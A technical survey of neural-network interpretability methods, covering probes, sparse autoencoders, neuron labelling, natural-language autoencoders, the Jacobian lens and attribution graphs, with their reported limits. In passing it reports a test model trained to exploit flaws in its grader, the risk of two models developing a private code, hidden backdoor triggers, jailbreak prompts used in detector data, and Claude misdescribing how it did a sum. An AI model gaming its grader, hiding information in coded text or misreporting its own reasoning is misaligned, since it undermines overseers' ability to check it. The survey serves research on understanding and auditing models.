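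*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are so correlated that they carry almost the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, where "complete" means that it puts all the features in order. The core of the argument is that if two equally good models rely on the same two cues in opposite orders, a single ranking can't be right for both. A computer has checked the proof in the Lean language. The result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rank the cues in a dataset in general. It matters less for a developer with one fixed network, since a faithful ranking for that network doesn't have to suit a retrained one.

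### Finding cues without naming them first

Some newer methods try to find shortcuts that nobody suspected. In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) trained networks to recognise five kinds of sound. For each kind, they made a training set in which every recording of that sound also contained an unrelated one, such as laughter with applause. They then tested each network on recordings with and without the unrelated sound.

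Their method first silences or replaces short segments of a recording to see which ones affect the network's answer. It then keeps the most important tenth and silences the rest. Six language models that can process audio describe what remains, and another language model looks for descriptions that recur in 30 recordings of one class but not in other classes. The final list contains only descriptions that at least three of the six audio models support.

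| Target sound | Planted cue | Accuracy with cue | Accuracy without cue | Matching description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | 94.3% | 86.8% | "Laughter" |
| Car | Male speech | 89.7% | 76.7% | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid | Female speech | 84.7% | 57.9% | "Speaking" |
| Bird | Wind | 88.9% | 71.3% | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog | Clock | 79.1% | 79.7% | none |

Accuracy here is the average of the share of target recordings the network recognised and the share of other recordings it correctly rejected. It fell significantly without the planted cue for four networks, so Bolaños and colleagues concluded that those four had learned the shortcut. Their method clearly identified three of the cues but described the fourth, wind, only vaguely. Listening to the relevant segments could have clarified the description, and one of the six audio models did mention wind.

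The method never reported a planted cue for a network that hadn't learned one. But for a network trained on applause without laughter, it listed "Explosion" and "Beep". "Explosion" was probably a mistaken description of dense clapping, and "Beep" may have come from music that the method had cut into short pieces. A developer who didn't know the planted cue would have had to investigate both. This test was also easier than the one with the blurred background, because sounds such as laughter and speech have obvious names.

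Another approach is to look for the shortcut in the training data. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the corner of training pictures of sheep but not cows. The network came to rely on the square and often mistook sheep without one for cows. On such a test picture, Grad-CAM mainly marked the sheep. It could not mark the square, whose absence caused the mistake.

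Bacha and George first calculate which training pictures most affected the model's answer for a test picture. For each training picture, they find the change in the weights that would most reduce the loss on it, and compare that with the corresponding change for the test picture. If the two changes are similar, learning from one picture helps with the other. They then calculate how this similarity depends on each pixel of the training picture. This gives a heatmap of the training picture instead of the test picture, and the heatmap marked the red square.

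They also used CIFAR-10 to test whether the marked pixels mattered. They kept only the top 20% of pixels in an influential training picture, replaced the rest with the dataset's average colour and trained the network for one more step. The loss on the test picture fell by 0.078 on average. When they kept a random 20% of the pixels instead, it rose by 0.083. The heatmaps therefore contained information about training, although the test covered only one extra step. The method also needs access to the training data, which an outside auditor may not have.

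### Shortcuts inside the network

Researchers have also looked for planted shortcuts in a network's components. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, introduced a "neuron spurious score", which measures how much a neuron depends on spurious features. They wanted to know how and where networks encode these features because existing methods for reducing dependence on them work only in some cases. If only a few neurons depended on a spurious feature, developers might be able to remove the shortcut by changing those neurons.

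However, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found shortcuts spread across many layers. In one experiment, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of each CIFAR-10 picture. ResNet-18 misclassified 4.3% of test pictures with random digits when the training digits had also been random, and 25.3% when the training digits had nearly always indicated the label.

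To find the source of the extra errors, they divided the network into six blocks of layers and trained mixed versions, in which some blocks learned from pictures with random digits and others from pictures with misleading ones. Protecting a single block from the misleading digits removed up to 66% of the extra errors, depending on the block. But exposing a single block to them while protecting the other five produced at most about 5% of the extra errors. The reductions from protecting each block in turn add up to 144%, so they overlap, and the shortcut can't be split into a separate part for each block.

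Earlier blocks mostly encoded the planted cue, while later ones were more responsible for losing the features that would have worked on clean data. In ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, training the last layer on clean data removed about two thirds of the extra errors, even though every earlier block had learned from misleading backgrounds. This fits the improvement Kirichenko and colleagues got by retraining only the last layer. Networks also tended to encode the digits in earlier layers than they did a correlation between gender and hair colour in photographs of faces. Because the location depends on the cue, a developer who doesn't know the cue has no obvious layer to inspect.

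### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scan with a standard method. The analysis tested many small regions of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so by chance some appeared to respond to the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), by Méloux and colleagues, argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem. Feature attribution, sparse autoencoders (which break activations down into labelled components) and even some methods for testing causes can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

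Méloux and colleagues demonstrated the problem with probes, simple classifiers that read a chosen property from a network's activations. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using BERT's activations. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights also did well, and the trained network's result was not statistically distinguishable from theirs at any layer. The probes' success therefore did not show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment. An untrained network still passes on information about which words are in the text, and a probe can learn from its own training that "terrible" is negative.

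The remedy they propose is to run the whole analysis again on networks that cannot contain the mechanism in question. Let T be a measure of how well an explanation fits, such as a probe's accuracy. After calculating T for the trained network and for B randomised ones, the probability of doing this well by chance is estimated as

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with a T at least as high) / (B + 1)

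If 7 of 100 random networks match or beat the trained one, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is usually considered too high to rule out chance. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the conventional threshold of 0.05 if none does as well as the trained one, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

What a probe shows about training depends on the model used for comparison. In another experiment, Méloux and colleagues predicted the locations of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160m. They compared it with a version that was mostly randomised but kept the trained word representations, which already contained a good deal of geographical information. Predictions from the original model were still significantly better in its final layers, so it had apparently learned something about geography beyond those word representations. In the sentiment experiment, the probes gave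 no good evidence that training had put information about sentiment into BERT's activations, though the activations may still contain it.

Comparison with random networks is a minimum standard, and some false explanations will pass it. If several incompatible explanations fit a trained network equally well, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report all of them, along with the uncertainty in each result and the questions the explanation should answer. For a heatmap, they suggest T could be the correlation between the attribution scores and the measured effects of changing the corresponding parts of the input.

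## Reading what a network represents

The probes that Méloux and colleagues trained on BERT read the network's activations. Any cue that affects the answer has to affect the activations first, even if nobody has thought to look for it. A tool that translated activations into words could therefore reveal cues that edits and heatmaps miss.

In a language model, most such tools read the residual stream, a list of several thousand numbers for each word of the text. Every layer reads this list and adds to its numbers. Below, h is the list for one word at one layer.

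### Probes

To build a linear probe, researchers run labelled inputs through the network, save h for each one, and fit weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

is close to 1 for inputs that have a property and close to 0 for the rest. Here w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The weights define a direction, and the probe measures how far h lies along it.

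A successful probe shows that the network encodes the property, but not that the network uses it. The fitting procedure uses only activations and labels, not the network's output, so it finds the same w whether or not later layers respond to that direction. For example, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on pairs of digits, and it encoded the bottom digit but based its predictions on the top one.

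A probe is also a trained model, so it too can learn a shortcut. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to recognise prompts in which the user wants help with something harmful. The harmful and harmless prompts came from separate collections that differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in a bracket. Probes could detect these differences, so the researchers made the formatting uniform. Without that step, a probe meant to detect harmful intent might have relied partly on brackets, much as the early COVID-19 networks relied partly on signs of where an X-ray came from.

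A linear probe can miss information that is present in the activations. Suppose two activations are each +1 or −1, and a later layer responds to whether they are equal. No linear probe can classify more than three of the four combinations correctly, even though the two numbers determine the answer. To train a probe, someone must also name the property and collect examples of it, so probes can't find a cue that nobody suspects.

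### Neurons and superposition

Developers looking for unsuspected cues can start with the network's own parts. Each layer of a language model has an attention component, which moves information between words, and a component made of neurons. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream. If every neuron responded to only one thing, developers could label them all and see which labels applied to a given input.

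Early results were discouraging. One neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Only 5,203 of the neurons, or 1.7%, had an explanation that accounted for more than half of the variation in their activity.

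One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction instead of a neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features. It can use three directions 120 degrees apart:

boat = (1, 0)

snow = (−0.5, 0.87)

brick = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the input contains only a boat, the activations are (1, 0). Projecting them onto the three directions gives 1 for boat and −0.5 for each of the others, and replacing negative numbers with zero leaves only boat. If boat and snow occur together, each is 0.5 and brick is still zero. If all three occur, they cancel out and the information is lost. The scheme therefore works as long as few features are present at once. The first neuron's value changes with all three features, so anyone studying that neuron alone would call it polysemantic, although each feature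 has a consistent direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

If networks do store features this way, the directions have to be recovered before anyone can label them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to do that. It first turns h into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and then rebuilds h from them:

f = max(0, W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = b_d + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Each dᵢ is a learned direction of length 1, W_e is a matrix of learned weights, and b_e and b_d are learned constants. In the standard version, training minimises

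‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. A person or a language model then reads the texts on which a feature was strongest and gives the feature a label such as "legal language".

The penalty makes the SAE understate strong features and drop weak ones, even those the network uses. For a single feature with true strength a, the loss is lowest when the SAE's estimate is a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2.

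It is hard to tell whether an SAE has found a network's real features, because nobody has a list of them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing SAEs on artificial data made from features they had chosen. Three of the four SAE designs they tested explained about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features. An SAE can therefore reconstruct data well without finding the right directions.

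*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often got similar scores for label quality and reconstruction on language models with random weights and on trained ones. As with the probes on randomised copies of BERT, a good score doesn't prove that the method found something the model had learned.

### DeepMind's negative results

A DeepMind team asked whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help with a practical task, and so tried to avoid the question of what a model's true features are. If an SAE separates the concept of harmful intent from incidental details, a detector built from a few SAE features should work better on unfamiliar prompts than an ordinary probe, which can use anything in the activations.

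Smith and colleagues trained detectors on the activations of Gemma 2, a model with 9 billion weights, for 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text intended to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only how many words it contained. The 3,850 prompts in the final test came from other collections and used jailbreaks absent from training.

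Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature was enough to fit the training data. Detectors using about 20 features fitted it and worked on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The researchers trained ordinary probes on ĥ, the SAE's reconstruction, instead of h. These probes also did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. Gemma may also have no single concept of harmful intent, and the probe may have combined many weaker signals. In that case, the SAE might have worked as designed and still been less useful.

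SAEs did reveal the brackets and other formatting differences. The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to SAEs, because the ordinary probes benefited from the cleaned data. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could uncover spurious correlations about as well. They tested SAE probes on many classification problems, including ones with little data, and found that adding them to standard methods did not consistently improve results.

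DeepMind's team stopped prioritizing basic research on SAEs but kept them as a tool. The main experiment tested a property the researchers had already named, the kind of task probes do best. It provides less evidence about exploring a model without a hypothesis, and Smith and colleagues still thought SAEs promising for investigating unexplained failures.

### The dispute over legible neurons

SAEs are worth using only if neurons can't be read directly. Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that they mostly can. Cammarata helped discover some of the best-known polysemantic neurons while at OpenAI, and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability start-up.

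Researchers studied neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate directions. They estimate that about 90% of these directions have one main function, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata thinks earlier researchers mistook a neuron's related functions for unrelated ones. A neuron that detects the letters "iy" may come to detect "diy" during training, then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might find the combination arbitrary. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, he now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. He also retrained the image network where it was found with more modern design features, and reports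 that the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and he included a single number, 90%, mainly because early readers wanted one. The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researchers ignore it, and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. In the sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, but these samples were small and the 97% covers only strong activations.

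Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the claim. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a reason to want outside replication, though it doesn't make the estimate wrong.

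Goodfire's technical paper came out in November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word to a few of its many sub-networks (the "experts"). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The team then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

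- Another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire on a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- The researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
- Agents used the description to write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion words and word pieces.

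These tests are better than asking whether a label sounds plausible, because they require predictions. The first is fairly easy, though, since the label "Colorado" would distinguish most passages about Colorado from random text even if the neuron responded only to the state's ski resorts. The descriptions also work best for strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

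Other groups had reached related conclusions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computations as SAE features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of only what makes them fire. One neuron contributes "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which its automatic description missed. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%, because a neuron could still have unrelated effects in different texts. In *Part 2* (2026), they ran practical tests and found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword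 searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The critics mostly dispute how much follows from the claim. *Media Monitor* lists three of them. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internal processes. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because labelling a neuron is much easier than explaining what thousands of neurons compute together. Cammarata concedes that some readers have taken his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question.

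inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the sparsity result on 23 open models. The study fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and counted how many neurons each model had to keep for each word or word piece:

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
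| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

As models grew, the share of their neurons they needed fell, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number of neurons rose. Even if every label were correct, a full account of one step in the largest Gemma 3 model would have to combine 286,000 contributions. The counts don't show whether each neuron has only one function, and inneratom-ai has yet to publish a test of the 90% estimate. The study also found that neurons in two mixture-of-experts models looked selective largely because each expert already receives similar words. It didn't run that check on the model Goodfire used.

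testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks which texts Goodfire used and whether the labels would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that a model first meets in the prompt. This is an important question for developers. A neuron may reliably signal "recipes" across ordinary text and do something else on the unusual input that causes a failure.

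### Natural-language autoencoders

Neurons and SAEs produce lists of labels that someone still has to turn into an account of what the network has represented, whereas a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) produces sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method.

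An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h takes the place of one word. It writes an explanation, z, of up to about 500 words and word pieces. The second, the reconstructor, never sees h. It reads z and produces its own estimate of the activation, AR(z). Training minimises the average squared error between the two:

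L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

If the verbaliser leaves out something important, the reconstructor can't restore it, and the error L rises. The usual measure is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where V is the error from always guessing the average activation. A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than that guess, and 1 means it is perfect.

Before training, copies of the model produce nonsense when an activation replaces a word. In the first stage of training, the researchers therefore had another Claude model read texts and write what a language model would probably attend to at the end of each one. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from activations and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for explanations that lead to accurate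 reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to make better use of them. The finished NLAs explained 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

L does not require z to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while the score improved. Training now also penalises the verbaliser for drifting too far from its starting point. However, the first stage teaches the verbaliser another model's guesses about what activations contain, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

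They tested whether the explanations relied on a private code by rewording them. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also ran five tests in which they knew roughly what an activation should contain, and the explanations improved on these during training. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6. A language model that read the original text would probably have done well too, so these tests show that NLAs recover information but not that an NLA is needed to get it.

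A more demanding test was to edit an explanation and see whether the model's behaviour changed to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it normally ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, the NLA's explanation already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit in the explanation with a mouse and the carrots with cheese, ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to Claude's activation. With a large enough addition, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines it produced were odd.

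Because the edited explanation contained the word "mouse", the intervention might just have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number but also said that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation led to more odd answers than a random change to the activation did, even though neither word is a number. But Claude's preference for even numbers was fragile and didn't reproduce on Anthropic's public service.

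The main weakness of NLAs is that their explanations include made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a smaller Claude model to check claims about the text an activation came from, and found that a substantial share were false. Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. For a passage on Korean historical records, the explanation got the general subject right but named a chronicle the passage never mentions. One plausible reason is that the activation encodes the theme, and the verbaliser, which is a full language model, fills in details that would fit. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

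Two patterns help to distinguish true claims from false ones. True claims were more likely to recur in the explanations for neighbouring words, and deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, though the second pattern was too noisy to settle individual cases. The researchers found both patterns in claims that could be checked against the text. Nobody knows whether claims about the model's internal state, such as "the model suspects a test", are false more or less often than these. In their case studies of Claude models, the researchers therefore used NLAs to suggest explanations and other methods to check them.

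NLAs also take a lot of computing power. For a model with 27 billion weights, the second training stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The trained NLA then generates several hundred words to explain each activation, so using it on every step of a text longer than about 10,000 words and word pieces is impractical.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic published a method that takes less compute, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens produces a ranked list of words that an activation makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later.

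It relies on derivatives, as gradient heatmaps do. A small change to h at layer ℓ spreads through the remaining layers and changes the activations in the last one, both at the same word and at later words. The Jacobian is the matrix that records how much each number in the last layer changes for a small change in each number of h. The researchers averaged this matrix over about 1,000 prompts and over all pairs of earlier and later positions:

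J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

For any new activation h, the lens computes J_ℓh and applies the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt. An older method, the logit lens, skips J_ℓ and applies the last step directly to h, as if every layer represented information the same way.

The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about an old painting. Partway through the sentence, "orange" was the highest-ranked word in several layers, although the model wrote nothing about fruit. When the side task was to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". The lens's word lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

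The paper's larger claim is that the representations found by the J-lens have a role in language models similar to that of a "global workspace" in the brain. Global workspace theory, from neuroscience, holds that the brain makes a small selection of its information available to many processes at once, and that people can report this selection and reason with it. The researchers take no position on whether models have experiences, and they note that transformers lack several parts of the brain architecture that the theory describes.

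To measure how much the lens covers, the researchers approximated each activation by combining a small number of lens directions, usually no more than 25. This part of the activation accounted for at most 10% of the variance in any layer, but it had a disproportionate effect on what the model wrote. The researchers split the representation of a concept such as "soccer" into a part that lens directions could express, which accounted for a median of 6% to 7% of its variance, and a remainder. They then tried to change which item the model named by swapping one concept for another. Swapping only the first part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder with equal strength.

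Over 90% of the representation had almost no effect on the answer, which is a good example of the difference between encoding information and using it. However, this result is partly built into the method, because the J-lens selects directions for their effect on words. The rest of the representation may well matter for things other than naming a concept.

Anthropic invited an outside interpretability researcher to review the paper publicly. The reviewer found the evidence for some kind of working memory strong, especially the experiments in which changing an intermediate step changed the final answer. The reviewer considered the lens a useful approximation that will miss some concepts and misreport others, and thought it better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. The reviewer's group reproduced several of the results on Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 prompts to calculate the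 average.

An independent test on GPT-2 failed to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens. Judged by how highly each lens ranked the word that the model was about to produce, the J-lens did worse in all 11 layers tested in the small version and in 22 of 23 in the medium one. It also did worse at predicting words up to five places ahead, which should have been its strength, and using more text to calculate the average didn't help. GPT-2 is an old model with at most 355 million weights in these tests, and earlier work had found that the logit lens suits it unusually well. The failure therefore doesn't refute the results on much larger models, but it is evidence against assuming that the J-lens is better everywhere.

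### What the tools leave unread

None of these tools reads a whole network, and their published figures for coverage measure different things:

| Tool | Coverage reported | What it can leave unread |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One chosen property | All other properties, and information that isn't laid out along a line |
| SAE | About 71% of variance in artificial data, but 7–9% of the true features | Weak or rare features |
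| Neuron labels | All but 2–4% of neuron directions in Qwen3-32B, by Cammarata's estimate | Attention, weak activations and the joint effect of many neurons |
| NLA | 60–80% of variance at one layer | Other layers, and anything the verbaliser can't put into words |
| J-lens | At most 10% of variance in any layer | Concepts with no single word, and most early layers |

A tool can also explain a high share of the variance and still miss an important cue. Suppose a cue occurs in one text in 1,000 and, when it does, moves the activation by a distance whose square equals the total variance. Because the cue is so rare, this large shift contributes only 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.1%, of the variance. A tool could miss the cue completely and still explain 99.9%. Hidden triggers, which make a model misbehave only when a certain phrase appears, are similarly rare.

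The choice of layer also affects what an NLA reveals. Anthropic trained a test model to exploit known flaws in the system grading it. An NLA just before the middle layer produced explanations that mentioned those flaws. Explanations from NLAs two thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular habits that resulted from the flaws, but not the flaws themselves. A developer who had read only the later layer would have missed the connection between the habits and the flaws.

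A model can use information that the lens does not show. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers gave Claude a passage in the past tense and asked for the next word. Claude's answer fitted the tense, but "past" never appeared among the top words in the lens. When they asked about the time of the events instead, "past" did appear while Claude was reading the same passage.

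The more reliably a tool detects the cues a model uses, the more a missing label should reassure a developer. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model uses a certain cue, and that the tool falsely reports the cue in 5% of cases where the model doesn't use it. If the tool detects 60% of the cues that models use, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 4.5%. If it detects only 8%, the chance falls to 9.7%. Researchers can measure the detection rate for features they have planted themselves, but not for cues that a model picked up without anyone noticing.

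## Tracing causes inside a network

A label such as "rabbit" shows at most that a network encodes something about rabbits. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to change the activation and see how the output responds, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with Claude's couplet about the rabbit. Similar experiments can trace how one step of a computation leads to the next.

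### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes part of a network's activations, usually by setting them to zero or to their average over many inputs. Patching replaces them with the activations from a different input. Steering adds or subtracts a chosen direction in the activations to change the output in an intended way.

The toy network from earlier computes its waterbird score as 3h₁ + 0h₂, where h₁ represents the background and h₂ represents the bird. For a waterbird on water, both numbers are 1 and the score is 3. Ablating h₂ leaves the score at 3, while ablating h₁ lowers it to 0. Patching in h₁ from a picture of a forest changes the score to −3. These interventions show that the bird does not affect the score, which a probe could not show.

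These experiments are counterfactual edits to the network's own numbers, so nobody has to produce a realistic picture of a gull in a forest. But the edited activations may be unlike any the network would otherwise compute. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 8 and 10. Setting it to 0 removes information, but it also gives later layers a value they have never received from that neuron, so their outputs may be abnormal. Setting it to its average of 9 is less disruptive. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a study of neurons in ordinary language models, reports that replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with values from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

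Ablation can also miss a cause. If two parts of a network are each enough to produce an answer, removing one doesn't change the answer. Later layers sometimes compensate for a part that researchers have removed. Patching can suggest a false cause by activating a route that the network doesn't normally use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites published examples of both problems.

Steering needs similar caution, because a strong enough push can change an output whether or not the model normally relies on that direction. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answer with a synonym of "small" when the prompt asked for its opposite. They had to set the synonym features to six times their strength in a prompt that asks for a synonym. The result shows that those features can control the output, but it is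 weaker evidence about what the model does without intervention.

### Building an attribution graph

A language model has far too many parts for anyone to ablate every combination of them. An attribution graph maps the steps behind one word of a response, which gives researchers an idea of what to test. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Circuit Tracing*:

1. Train a more readable stand-in for the network's neurons. It resembles an SAE, except that its features have to reproduce what the neurons add to the residual stream. The stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
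2. Run one prompt through it, with the attention patterns fixed as they were in the original model. Wherever the stand-in's numbers are off, add an error term to make up the difference, so that the result matches the original exactly on that prompt.
3. Draw a node for each word of the prompt, each active feature, each error term and each likely next word.
4. Draw edges between the nodes to represent the estimated influence of one on another.
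5. Remove the nodes and edges that matter least to the answer. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%.
6. Label the remaining features and group those that play the same role.
7. Suppress or swap groups of features in the original model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The influence of feature s on feature t is a_s × w_st, where a_s is the strength of s on this prompt and w_st is the weight of the connection from s to t. Influences on a node add up. If "Texas" has a strength of 2 and its connection to "say Austin" has a weight of 1.5, it contributes 3. If "capital" contributes 1 and the error terms contribute 0.5, the total is 4.5, and the graph predicts that deleting "Texas" would leave 1.5. Nobody can label the error terms, so their share is a rough measure of what the graph leaves unexplained.

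Lindsey and colleagues used the method to study how Claude completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" to "Texas", and another from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". To test this, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". The model therefore uses the state as an intermediate step, though the graph also had direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" that contributed to the answer.

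### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly which ones activate each feature. For 36 + 59, the graph showed two main routes. One led from features for the approximate sizes of the two numbers to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other led from a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described a different method.

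Ameisen and colleagues checked the routes by setting groups of features to the negative of their normal values:

| Suppressed features | Effect on the answer to 36 + 59 |
|---|---|
| Number ending in 6 | 98 |
| Number ending in 9 | 91 |
| Number ending in 6 plus number ending in 9 | Spread over a range of about 5 |
| Sum ending in 95 | Spread over a wider range |

Suppressing the features for a final 6 or 9 disrupted the last digit but left the feature for "near 92" mostly intact, which is good evidence that the routes are separate. The exact answers are harder to explain. Suppressing the 6 gave 98, which would make sense if the model were now adding 9 to 9, but by the same logic suppressing the 9 should have given 92, and it gave 91. The researchers advise against reading much into these numbers.

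The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts that don't look like sums, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model could work out that this volume appeared in 1995 by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A developer who tested only prompts with plus signs would not have learned that the model can use volume numbers to predict dates.

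### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They add that the figure is hard to quantify, and it depends on what they found satisfying. The published cases are the successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does on each prompt.

The stand-in is also an imperfect copy. Without error terms, the largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on about half the test prompts, which excluded those where the original was wrong or very confident. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second of ablating the first, so the graphs are useful for choosing experiments. Predictions of an intervention's effects became much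 less accurate many layers after the intervention.

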